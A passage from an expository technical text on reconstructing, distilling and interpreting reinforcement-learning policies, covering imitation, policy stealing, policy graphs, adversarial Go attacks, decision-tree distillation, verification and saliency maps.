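| 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 2.0 |

These figures assume that the copy makes one mistake per thousand steps. If tested only on states recorded from the original, the copy would agree with it 99.9 per cent of the time in every row. A copy can therefore closely match the original on those states and still end up in different ones.

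### Predicting an agent after a few episodes

Behaviour cloning also starts afresh with each new agent, whereas people draw on past experience. A driver who has seen thousands of others can often guess within seconds what a stranger is about to do. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network, the ToMnet, to use past experience in a similar way.

The ToMnet has three parts. The first compresses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers describing its character. The second summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The third uses both summaries and the current state to predict the agent's next action, the object it will eventually take and the squares it will visit. The agents moved around small grids with walls and coloured objects. The ToMnet was given the whole grid and every move, but not the agents' weights,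 rewards or identities.

In one experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the ToMnet on 120 deep policies and tested it on 120 others. Some agents were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and the rest had both sight and memory. The ToMnet inferred an agent's type from five past episodes and adjusted its predictions accordingly. For example, it predicted that blind agents would keep going until they hit a wall. It also separated the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, those that explored by following the wall on their right and those that followed the wall on their left.

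Another experiment tested whether the ToMnet could allow for an agent's mistaken beliefs. An agent saw its favourite object, walked away to reach a required square, and would normally have gone back. Sometimes the objects swapped places while it was away. If the swap happened within two squares of the agent, it became much less likely to turn back. If the swap happened further away, the agent could not see it and behaved as before. The ToMnet's input included every swap, yet it predicted that an agent would often return to the old location when the agent could not see the swap. Its predictions changed gradually with distance, even though the agents' field of view had a sharp edge. The pattern was similar when the ToMnet was trained without any swaps.

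These predictions are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot identify a goal, because the ToMnet does not have to identify a reward function and it learns assumptions about agents from its training population. Its predictions became worse when Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on simple random agents from a different population. An outsider watching a commercial agent will rarely have 120 closely related agents to train on. The outsider may also see less of the world than the agent does, which the experiments did not test.

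Rabinowitz and colleagues built another version that predicted the agents' beliefs directly, but they had to train it on reports that the agents produced through an extra output. An observer of a private policy would not have those reports. The agents' networks computed both the reports and the actions from the same memory, so the reports did not cause the actions.

### Asking about the copy's mistakes

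An observer with query access can deal with drift more directly. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The observer first trains a copy on recorded behaviour and lets it act, then queries the original policy for the action it would take in each state the copy reached. The observer adds these actions to the records, retrains the copy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. When the copied driver drifts towards the kerb, the observer can therefore record how the original would steer away from it and train the copy on that example.

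The copy's error rate ε is now measured on the states that the copy visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original policy takes over afterwards. The extra cost of using the copy then grows like uεT, apart from terms that shrink as the rounds continue. In a wide lane, u might equal the cost of two or three steps of poor driving. On a cliff road, one wrong action could spoil the rest of the episode, making u as large as T, so the extra cost would again grow like εT².

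DAgger also depends on which queries the owner allows. A passenger on an automated bus, for example, cannot place it beside the kerb to see how it reacts. DAgger asks only about states that the copy reaches, so it would probably never find the one exceptional state among a trillion in the warehouse example.

### How much behaviour gives away

Engineers developed imitation methods mainly to train capable robots, but they can also measure how much of a private policy an outsider could reconstruct. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) trained rough copies of an agent's policy from as few as 1,000 recorded steps of CartPole, a task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Their observer did not interfere with the agent but could see its rewards.

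*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) assumes an observer who can run the agent in its normal environment and see the states and chosen actions. The observer can't set the states, see the probabilities behind the actions, or learn anything about the network or its training from the owner. This is a little more than observation access, since the observer decides when and how often the agent runs.

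The method first uses a classifier to predict, from a sequence of actions, which family of training algorithms produced the policy. The observer then trains a copy with an algorithm from that family, using imitation learning that rewards the copy when a second network cannot tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

In the first stage, the classifier identified the correct family an average of 82.4 per cent of the time on CartPole, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing among the five families. Its accuracy ranged from 54 per cent for one family to 99 per cent for another. The sequences of left and right pushes therefore contained evidence about a training process that the observer had never seen.

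The main result of the second stage is 97 per cent fidelity. Chen and colleagues took 100 actions from each policy in each state and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. For one common training algorithm, the divergence was below 0.05 in 97 per cent of states. This does not mean that the copy chose the same action 97 per cent of the time. If the original pushed left 50 times out of 100 and the copy 65 times, the divergence would still be below 0.05.

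The copies were still much closer to the originals than policies that Chen and colleagues trained from scratch with the same algorithm, so the similarity did not come just from learning the same task. Copies made with the wrong algorithm family also rarely earned high rewards. The match in rewards is less impressive than the match in behaviour, because the procedure repeats the imitation until a copy performs well enough. All the imitation results come from CartPole, which has two actions and a state of four numbers, so they give little indication of how many observations it would take to copy a policy for driving on a busy road.

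Even a copy that always acts as the original does would not reveal the original's parameters. Adding 2 to all three scores in the MountainCar policy changes three of its nine numbers without changing which score is highest in any state. Large networks allow many more such changes. If an engineer doubles the weights and bias feeding into a unit that computes max(0, z) and halves the weights leading out of it, the network's output stays the same. Chen and colleagues also point out that some units never contribute to the output, so no observer can infer those units' parameters from it.

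The copy is useful because its owner can inspect its internal workings. But the copy is also a network, and may be just as hard to read as the original. What an engineer learns about its workings also may not be true of the original, which could produce the same actions in a different way.

### Turning a log into a graph

A policy graph summarises an agent's behaviour in terms that people choose. They write a few statements that are either true or false of each state, such as "the pole is falling left", and a program groups the recorded states in which the same statements hold. For each group s, the program estimates P(a | s) by counting how often the agent took each action, and P(s′ | a, s) by counting how often each group followed each action. The graph therefore describes the environment's responses as well as the agent's choices.

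Suppose a warehouse robot makes 110 delivery runs. Each run starts with the loaded robot in an aisle and ends when it unloads or turns back.

| Situation | Times seen | Action | Times taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 200 | go | 180 | bay 100, aisle 40, blocked 40 |
| Aisle | | wait | 20 | aisle 20 |
| Blocked | 50 | wait | 40 | aisle 30, blocked 10 |
| Blocked | | turn back | 10 | run ends |
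| Bay | 100 | unload | 95 | run ends with a delivery |
| Bay | | turn back | 5 | run ends |

When the robot's way is blocked, it waits with an estimated probability of 40/50, or 0.8. If it waits, the way is clear at the next step with probability 30/40, or 0.75. A manager can read both numbers without knowing anything about the network that controls the robot.

In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (2021), Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao tested whether such a graph captures enough of a policy to replace it. They recorded 2,000 CartPole runs from each trained agent, built a graph with ten statements, and made a new policy that took the most common action for each group, but the pole kept falling. The explanations drawn from the graph had seemed reasonable to people, but the statements could not describe a pole that leaned to one side but remained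 stable. With two more statements to cover this case, the new policy succeeded in 78.16 per cent of runs, compared with 78.65 per cent for the original networks.

Although those success rates were nearly equal, the graph's policy failed noticeably more often between about steps 25 and 50, probably because its broad groups were too crude for a pole leaning far over. Two policies can therefore fail equally often but in different situations, which matters to anyone using one to predict when the other will fail.

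### Adding goals to the graph

A graph of this kind shows what usually happens next, but people who ask why an agent acted often want to know the purpose. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) let the user propose a "desire", defined as an action in a certain set of situations, such as the warehouse robot unloading at the bay. The "intention" in any situation is the probability, calculated from the graph, that the robot will go on to fulfil that desire.

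At the bay this probability is 0.95. Let x be the probability from the aisle and y the probability from a blocked position. The counts give two equations:

x = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3x + 0.2y

y = 0.6x + 0.2y

Their solution is x ≈ 0.86 and y ≈ 0.65. The graph also gives a reason to wait when the way is blocked. Waiting raises the chance of delivery from 0.65 to 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.65, or about 0.81, while turning back reduces it to zero.

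The user also chooses a commitment threshold, below which the method does not attribute an intention. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot counts as intending to deliver when it is in the aisle or at the bay, which covers 300 of the 350 recorded steps. From those steps, it goes on to deliver with an average probability of 0.89. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 covers every step but reduces the average to 0.86. In general, a lower threshold can explain more of the agent's behaviour, but the explanations turn out wrong more often.

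Sometimes the proposed desires explain none of an agent's behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested agents in Overcooked, a kitchen game in which two players make and serve onion soup. In one kitchen layout, an agent was never in a position to fulfil any of the three desires they had proposed. The user can then suggest other desires, but may not think of the right one.

The choice of statements can also hide important behaviour, even in a graph with low entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next action remains once the situation is known. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues imagine an agent at a traffic light that shows yellow 50 per cent of the time, red 45 per cent and green 5 per cent. The agent always goes left on yellow and up on green, and chooses at random between left, down and right on red. Only moving up affects its reward, which is positive on green and negative on red. A graph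 that groups yellow with green has an average action entropy of about 0.96 bits, which looks better than the roughly 1.15 bits from grouping red with yellow. But the first graph hides the only rule that earns the agent a reward, because moving up on green appears as an odd move that occurs 9 per cent of the time in the combined group.

### Letting an algorithm choose the groups

TripleTree (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) finds the groups automatically. It builds a decision tree that splits the state space into boxes, using thresholds such as "speed below 0.045". An ordinary decision tree would group states in which the agent takes the same action. TripleTree also groups states in which the agent earns similar returns and the state changes in a similar way, and the user sets the weight of each criterion. It also estimates how often the agent moves from one box to another. The observer needs to see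 rewards as well as states and actions, and each number in the state must already mean something to a person.

Bewley and Lawry built a tree with 450 boxes from 100,000 observations of a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. The policy was the best performer in a public collection of trained agents. Although the task is symmetrical, the tree showed that the policy was lopsided, which its high average score had not revealed. Approaches from the right were wider and sometimes missed the landing zone, so the craft had to shuffle along the ground into place. When tilted one way, the craft returned smoothly to upright, but when tilted the other way, it tended to overshoot.

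TripleTree also produces statements such as "the action would be different if the speed were at least 0.045". These statements describe the tree, whose predictions for the lander still contained substantial errors. An observer who can query the original policy could test such a statement by inputting a slightly higher speed.

### Records without names

Sometimes an observer does not know which agent took which action. Stock exchanges publish orders without the traders' names, so outsiders cannot follow one trader from one order to the next. With k strategies and n orders, there are kⁿ ways to assign the orders to strategies, or about 10³⁰ ways for two strategies and 100 orders.

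*K-SHAP* (Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2023) first trains a single model to predict the action in every record, as if one agent had produced them all. It then uses SHAP, a standard explanation method, to calculate how much each feature of the market contributed to each prediction. SHAP compares the model's output with and without a feature, and averages the difference over combinations of the other features. A clustering algorithm then groups records with similar contributions. Two orders to buy would tend to land in different groups if recent price movements drove one prediction and the balance of waiting orders drove the other.

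Coletta and colleagues report that K-SHAP performed about twice as well as existing methods in a simulated market where the true strategies were known. They also tried it on real records from the NASDAQ exchange. Nobody could check the resulting groups against the traders' identities, so the researchers measured how well separated the groups were and whether the groupings helped with a later prediction task.

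In the algorithm as printed, the explanation depends on the market state and the shared model, but not on the action the trader took. If one trader buys and another sells in the same state, both records therefore receive the same explanation and end up in the same group. The user also has to choose the number of strategies in advance. The groups are best read as suggestions about where different strategies may exist, since a regulator would need the traders' identities to confirm them.

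### Training an opponent to find failures

Graphs and trees summarise what an agent usually does. To find rare failures, a tester has to seek out unusual situations, and in a competitive game one way to do so is to train an opponent. The policy under test becomes part of the opponent's environment, and the opponent earns reward by beating that policy.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. These opponents won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they did not play Go well. The most striking attack led KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups. The opponent then surrounded the ring and captured it, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. KataGo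 had played millions of games against itself in training without learning to avoid this attack.

Finding the ring attack took more access than a player on a Go server has. The researchers kept KataGo's weights fixed and let the opponent play it as often as necessary. While planning a move, the opponent could also run KataGo's network on any position to predict its reply. This was grey-box access, because the opponent did not use the weights directly or calculate gradients through them. Using the attack takes much less access, and a strong human player learned it and won without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs.

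In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. One trained KataGo on hand-built positions that illustrated the attack. Another alternated between training new opponents and training KataGo against them. The third replaced KataGo's network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood freshly trained opponents, most of which found new versions of the ring attack.

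A repaired policy that survives the old attack may therefore still have much the same weakness. If a search finds a failure, anyone can replay the game to confirm it. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the policy may be sound, or the search may have been too short or started in the wrong place.

### Untried situations and hidden reasons

Comparing a copied policy with the original only in ordinary play can miss differences between them. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained CartPole agents to respond in a set way to five states that never occur in ordinary play, a technique owners can use to mark a policy as their own. The copies earned the same rewards as the originals in the normal environment but behaved quite differently in the marked states. This held for all three training algorithms they tried.

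An observer with query access would find the planted responses only by trying those five states. The copy doesn't show which states to try, because it produces an action for unfamiliar states just as it does for familiar ones.

Inferring the robot's reasons is a separate problem. The warehouse graph supports the explanation that the robot waits in order to complete its delivery, but only because the user proposed delivery as the desire. The same 40 decisions to wait might have fitted a desire to avoid collisions equally well. An observer who can query the policy could test whether the person in the aisle triggers the waiting by replacing them with a pallet, but this would not settle what the robot is trying to achieve.

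A graph built from a log cannot replace such a test. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with questions about actions the agent rarely or never took in a given situation. The log contains little or no evidence of what would have followed. They suggest that answering these questions would require a causal model of the agent and its world.

Even unlimited queries could not distinguish between some explanations of a policy's behaviour. One network might make the robot wait because it has detected a person, and another because it has failed to detect clear floor. Two such networks could choose the same action in every possible state, yet behave differently once an engineer trained both a little further.

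## Experiments that rewrite a network as a short program

An observer who can query a network freely and has a simulator of its environment can copy the network's policy into a form that people can follow, such as a small decision tree, a formula or a few lines of code. Developers do the same with networks they trained themselves, and some intend to discard the network afterwards.

### Two routes to a readable policy

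Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, distinguish direct and indirect ways to get a readable policy. The direct way is to search among readable policies for one that earns a high return. The indirect way is to train a network by ordinary reinforcement learning and then distil it, which means training a simpler model to imitate the network.

Training a decision tree directly is difficult because trees do not suit the usual training methods. Engineers improve a network by making many tiny changes to its weights, each of which slightly changes the output. Moving a threshold in a tree from 0.50 to 0.51 may change nothing, or it may abruptly send some states down a different branch. But standard software can routinely fit a tree to labelled examples, and a trained network can supply the labels because it gives an action for every state.

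### How VIPER builds a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used distillation method. Like DAgger, VIPER collects records in rounds by querying the network in the states that the latest decision tree reaches. Before fitting each new tree, it gives every recorded state s the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V and Q are the network's state-value and action-value functions. It then samples states in proportion to their weights and fits the tree to the sample. After the last round, it tests all the trees and keeps the best one.

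In the weight, V(s) is the expected return if the network acts from state s onwards. The second term, min Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes the worst possible action once and the network then takes over. The difference is the most that one wrong action can reduce the expected return. Suppose that for a warehouse robot in an empty aisle, going has an expected return of 10 and waiting has 9.9, so the weight is 0.1. When a person is in the way, waiting has an expected return of 10 and going has −90, so the weight is 100. If the records contain both states equally often, the second will appear about 1,000 times as often in the training set. A tree limited to a few tests will therefore use them to detect people.

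Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why counting mistakes is not enough. In one version, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with nine squares on each side. A side exit from the eighth square on the left leads to a prize of 30, and the last square on the right holds a prize of 29.5. Always going left matches the best policy on nine of ten moves, but the agent walks past the exit and earns nothing, whereas always going right differs from the best policy on nine of ten moves and earns 29.5.

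Weighting each mistake by the reward it actually loses would favour the second policy. VIPER's weight is cruder because it treats every mistake as if it were the worst action available. In this corridor, trying to leave where there is no exit ends the run with no reward. Almost every square therefore has the same weight, and weighted training would still favour always going left. The weight helps most when the mistakes a tree is likely to make are also the ones that lose the most reward.

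Bastani and colleagues used Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, to compare the smallest trees that reached a given score with and without the weights. The network played from images, but the trees received a short list of numbers, such as the position and velocity of the ball.

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

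The 769-node tree won every point in its tests, as the network did. For CartPole, a three-node tree, with one condition to check and two possible actions, was enough for a perfect score. The tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly less than the network, 4,014 against 4,189.

The benefit of the weights may depend on the setup. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, also distilled networks that play Pong, and found that trees of a given size did about equally well on average with or without the weights. They suggest the difference may come from how accurate the network's Q estimates are, what kind of tests the trees use, or how the researchers limit a tree's size. For networks that produce action probabilities but no Q values, VIPER uses the logarithms of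 the probabilities. The weight then depends on how much more probable the network makes some actions than others, which may have little to do with how much the choice of action affects future reward.

### Proving that a tree never loses

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly so that a computer could prove things about them. Each endpoint of a tree covers a box-shaped region of states in which the action is always the same. A program can therefore find how far a state can change before the action changes by measuring the distance to the nearest box with a different action. For the Pong tree, this took under 3 seconds for each of five states. A leading program for checking networks, tested on a Pong network and the same states, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

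A more ambitious proof concerned a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off the walls and the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen. The state is the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. Between bounces the ball moves in a straight line, so within each region of states a linear formula gives the next state. The tree divides the states into more regions, with one fixed action in each. Bastani and colleagues combined the formulas and the tree into a logical statement that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it will return there within 40 steps. If this always holds, the player can never lose, because the same guarantee applies again after each return. They then used a program called Z3 to search for a starting state that makes the statement false.

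VIPER had produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3 found a way for it to lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region, or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under 5 seconds that the player never loses.

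The proof required both a state made of named quantities and exact equations for how that state changes. Bastani and colleagues had no such equations for the Atari version of Pong, so they could check how sensitive the tree's actions were but not whether the tree could lose. For CartPole they used approximate equations and proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. The proofs also cover only the trees, not the networks they were derived from. The network did not lose from the position that defeated the 31-node tree, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether it loses from others.

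### Matching the network or playing well

A tree that plays as well as a network may still describe it badly. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, argues that researchers often fail to decide whether they want to replace the network or explain it. Researchers who plan to replace it should look for the tree with the highest return, whether or not it acts like the network. If they plan to keep using the network, they need a tree with high fidelity, and one that outperforms the network is a bad sign because it may hide the weaknesses they are trying to find.

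Bewley takes the dilemma from an earlier debate about classifiers. If a network mislabels a photograph, a simpler model can either repeat the mistake, which improves its fidelity to the network, or correct it, which improves its accuracy. The problem is worse for agents, because a state often has no single correct action, and policies that act very differently can earn the same return.

In one of Bewley's cases, researchers trained decision trees of various sizes to copy car-driving policies. The largest trees chose the right action more than 99.9 per cent of the time on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A single wrong choice at a bend can cause a crash, and the largest trees may have fitted details of the recorded driving that did not help once the car had drifted. In another case, researchers trained trees to copy a network that plays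 a Mario game, but the trees' reward levelled off about 30 per cent below the network's and did not improve when the researchers doubled the size of the tree.

Fidelity depends on which states the researcher samples. Suppose a driving network keeps to the middle of its lane, and a tree agrees with it in 99.9 per cent of those states but in only 60 per cent of states near the kerb. When the tree drives, it spends a tenth of its time near the kerb and the rest in the middle of the lane. Its fidelity is therefore 99.9 per cent on the states the network visits and about 96 per cent on the states the tree visits. For an inspector who wants to know what the network would do near a kerb, the relevant figure is 60 per cent.

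Bewley objects on these grounds to using proofs about VIPER's tree as proofs about the network, since VIPER trains the tree mostly on states that the tree reaches. The objection seems unfair to Bastani and colleagues, who set out to produce a tree that could replace the network. But it applies to anyone who offers such a proof as evidence that the network is safe.

### Skipping the imitation

Imitating a network may be the wrong way to get a small tree that performs well. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) instead optimise the tree directly. They describe the problem to an optimisation program as linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns include the test at each branching point of the tree, the action at each endpoint, and how often the agent takes each action in each state. The constraints require these frequencies to fit the environment's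 probabilities and the agent to take only the action that the tree selects. The program then searches for the tree with the highest expected return. If it runs long enough, it can prove that no other tree of that size does better.

Vos and Verwer limited their decision trees to seven tests and eight endpoints, and tried them on 13 small problems. On eight of the problems, the tree came close to the best return that any policy could earn. On a navigation problem with 125 states, a seven-test tree did as well as a 68-test tree that reproduced the best policy exactly.

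The difference from imitation was clearest in Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice while avoiding holes. On a 12-by-12 grid, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the directly optimised tree scored 0.68, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. The best policy often crosses the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its tree's few endpoints to copy the actions there. But the tree was too simple to reach that side, and it had too few endpoints left to avoid the holes on the left.

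After two hours, direct optimisation had equalled or beaten VIPER in 11 of the 13 problems. One exception was tic-tac-toe, the largest problem, with 2,424 states, where it scored 0.43 and VIPER scored 0.80. Direct optimisation's computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. It also needs a complete table of the environment's probabilities and rewards, while VIPER needs only a simulator.

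Imitation also causes problems when several agents have to cooperate. Suppose two robots have to guard two doors. A tree that learned alongside an expert partner may rely on that partner to take the other door, and fail when the partner is another small tree. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore grows the trees for a whole team together, one level at a time. At each step, it predicts what the partners' finished trees will do and drops training examples in which too few of them would act correctly. Milani and colleagues report better coordination than when they trained each tree separately. They judge the trees by performance because they intend to deploy the trees instead of the networks, which is the kind of explicit choice Bewley asks for.

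### Programs that people can edit

A tree can be needlessly long because of the kind of test it uses. In Pong, the right move depends largely on whether the ball is above or below the paddle. A tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate this comparison with many thresholds, such as whether the ball is below 40 or whether the paddle is below 35. A single test on the difference between the two heights can replace them.

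INTERPRETER, a distillation method that Kohler and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a decision tree test the difference between any two features. It ignores features that never change and prints the tree as a Python program. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks they were distilled from in six of the eight Atari games that Kohler and colleagues tried, while trees without these comparisons scored far below the networks.

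People can also edit the programs. In Seaquest, the game's instructions tell the player to rescue divers, but the agent earns its reward for shooting enemies, so both the network and the program learned to keep rescued divers on board without surfacing. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the start of the program that makes the submarine go up when it is carrying a diver. The share of runs in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.

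Their Pong program had a less obvious flaw. One of its six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle where one would expect the height of the ball. The two heights are 99.9 per cent correlated in ordinary play, so the mistake does no harm, but it lowers performance in a modified game where the opponent stays still after returning the ball. Replacing the paddle's height with the ball's in the program prevented this loss without any retraining.

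A mistake in the program does not show that the network made the same mistake. When two quantities are almost identical in the training data, the software that fits the tree can choose either, regardless of which one the network used. Testing the network in the modified game would give better evidence. If the owner keeps using the network, correcting the program does not correct the network.

Another of their experiments shows that a program can choose the same actions as a policy but use a different rule. Kohler and colleagues distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after planting, into a program that chose the same amount as the expert every time. But the program's first test subtracts the number of days since planting from a measure of nitrogen, and later tests compare nitrogen with the weight of the grain and the stage of growth.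 An agronomist confirmed that these quantities are relevant to how maize grows, but someone who read only the program would be unlikely to guess that the expert's rule depends only on the number of days since planting.

### From Shapley values to formulas

Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, explain a single action but do not let a reader predict the next one. Li and colleagues try to turn many such explanations into one rule. They record states from a trained agent and calculate the Shapley values for each. They sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions and find the points about equally far from the centres of two clusters. These points mark where the policy should switch between actions. Li and colleagues then fit a linear formula to the states these points came from.

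For one CartPole network, the result was

f = −0.5x − 0.687v − 1.09θ − ω − 0.018

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and the speed at which the angle is changing. The agent pushes left if f is positive and right otherwise. If the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole leans right by 0.05 and is falling right at 0.2, f is about −0.27. The agent pushes right, which moves the cart back under the pole. Formulas from three networks all achieved the maximum score in ten test runs.

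The formulas for MountainCar are harder to interpret. One of them pushes left if 0.35p − v − 0.3 is positive and right otherwise, where p is the car's position and v is its velocity. In the standard version of the task, p is at most 0.6 and v is never below −0.07, so the expression is always negative and the car would always push right. Its engine is too weak to reach the flag that way, yet Li and colleagues report that this policy outperformed the network it came from. The formula may be meant for rescaled inputs, and if so, a reader would need to know the scaling to use it.

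Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extend the method to two Atari games played from images. With many actions, a point between two clusters may also be close to several other clusters, so they label it with the action the original network would take there. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which make 36 pairs. The method keeps one point for each pair, so the trees and formulas for the whole game are fitted to 36 labelled states.

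The results are a newer example of Bewley's dilemma. In Ms. Pac-Man, a formula matched one network's action in 82.9 per cent of states but played badly. In Road Runner, a tree matched its network's action in only 54.7 per cent of states but scored slightly higher than the network. The tree could reasonably replace the Road Runner network, but it would misdescribe what the network does in almost half of states.

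These trees are short but still hard to read, because another part of the network first compresses the image into 16 unnamed numbers. A typical test is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that models trained on both images and language might help supply meaningful features.

### Comparing 40,000 small policies

Researchers who publish one tree for one game can easily pick a combination that works. Kohler and colleagues made a broader comparison in their 2025 study, which is also the source of the nine-number MountainCar policy. They distilled networks into about 40,000 small policies, which were linear formulas, trees that test one feature at a time, trees that test combinations of features, or small neural networks. Most of the policies were for simple control tasks, with about 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

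To compare these forms without recruiting thousands of readers, Kohler and colleagues measured a substitute for each of Lipton's two senses of simulatability: the time a computer takes to choose one action, and the size of the whole program in bytes. They first "unfolded" each policy by writing out every operation as a separate step in plain Python. Without unfolding, policies of the same type took about the same time to run regardless of size, because the software had optimised the calculation in ways that don't help a person working through it.

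The ranking depends on the measure, since trees beat small networks on time but a small network can beat a tree on size. No form was best across tasks. The best compromise between readability and reward was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for Pong. In the spacecraft task, only very simple policies earned less reward, and in Pong the most complex policies failed to solve the game.

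Both measures are only rough guides to what a person would find difficult. A computer can compare "feature 12" with a threshold about as quickly as it can compare a ball's height with one, but the second test is easier for a reader to understand. The measures are more useful for comparing policies that use the same named inputs.

### Whether to replace the network

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that when the stakes are high, people should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. As Vos and Verwer summarise her case, an explanation cannot capture everything a complex model does, so it may mislead people who rely on it. Rudin also disputes the assumption that an interpretable model must perform worse.

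The distillation experiments support the first part of this argument. The fertiliser program matched every action but gave a different reason, and the driving trees were 99.9 per cent accurate but did not drive safely. If the tree is itself the policy, there is no other policy for it to describe incorrectly. An error in the tree is an error in the agent, which an engineer can find and fix, as Bastani and colleagues did with their Pong tree.

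Support for the second part comes mostly from small problems. Depth-limited trees came close to the best possible return in eight of Vos and Verwer's 13 tasks, and a three-node tree was enough for CartPole. Rudin and two colleagues proved that a small tree can solve a class of mazes perfectly. Kohler and colleagues question whether those trees are interpretable, since the tests at their nodes combine several features and nobody measured how hard the trees are to follow.

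Critics reply that readable policies fall behind on harder tasks, and some evidence supports them. INTERPRETER's programs could not control two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper, or match the network at Tennis. In the 2025 comparison, distilled policies on average did worse than their networks on robot tasks and Atari games, and none solved Seaquest. However, the distilled policies that failed at Seaquest included small neural networks, so the problem may have been the policies' size rather than their readable form. The Seaquest result is also consistent with INTERPRETER's success in matching Atari networks, because the INTERPRETER study compared each program with the network it came from, while the 2025 comparison required a fixed score. A program can match a mediocre network without reaching that score.

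The gap has narrowed as methods have improved. VIPER's tree for HalfCheetah had almost 10,000 nodes and still performed slightly worse than the network it was copied from. INTERPRETER used at most 64 nodes to match a network on the same robot, though it was a different network from VIPER's.

A stronger reply is that most of these policies depend on features that someone else has prepared. The Atari programs get named object positions from separate software that reads the game's memory, rather than from the screen. A program cannot learn to surface for air in Seaquest if that software leaves out the oxygen gauge, or find its way through the maze in Ms. Pac-Man if the software treats the walls as background. Rudin's advice is easy to follow for a thermostat or an inventory system, which already works with named quantities. A robot with a camera would first need another network to find the objects.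 Its owner could then read the rule for stopping when a person is ahead, but not the computation that determines whether a person is there.

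## Experiments that look inside the network

A short program distilled from a network may produce the same actions in a different way, as the maize program did. Researchers with access to the weights can study the network itself by measuring how its output responds to changes in the input, training a classifier on its internal activations, or altering the activations and weights and observing what the agent does. These three methods give progressively stronger evidence about how the network works.

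### Maps of the pixels that matter

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari games from images of 80 by 80 pixels. Their method blurs a small patch of the current image, runs the network again, and compares the scores it gives to the possible actions before and after. The saliency of the patch is

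S = ½ × the sum, over all actions, of (score before − score after)²

Suppose an agent playing Pong gives "up" a score of 2.0 and "down" a score of 0.5. Blurring the ball changes these to 1.2 and 0.9, so the ball's patch has a saliency of ½ × (0.8² + 0.4²), or 0.4. If blurring an empty corner changes each score by 0.1, the corner has a saliency of 0.01. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction gives 256 saliency values, which a program displays as a coloured layer over the image.

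The formula can exaggerate a patch's importance. The action probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so they stay the same if blurring the patch raises both scores by 1, but the patch still gets a saliency of 1.

Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that won more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that its opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But saliency maps showed that as the ball approached, the agent's output depended almost entirely on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is deterministic.

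This is plausible, but the maps do not establish it. The method blurs only the current image, and the network has a memory, so it could have tracked the ball from earlier images. Blurring the current image would then have little effect.

### Testing a map by changing the game

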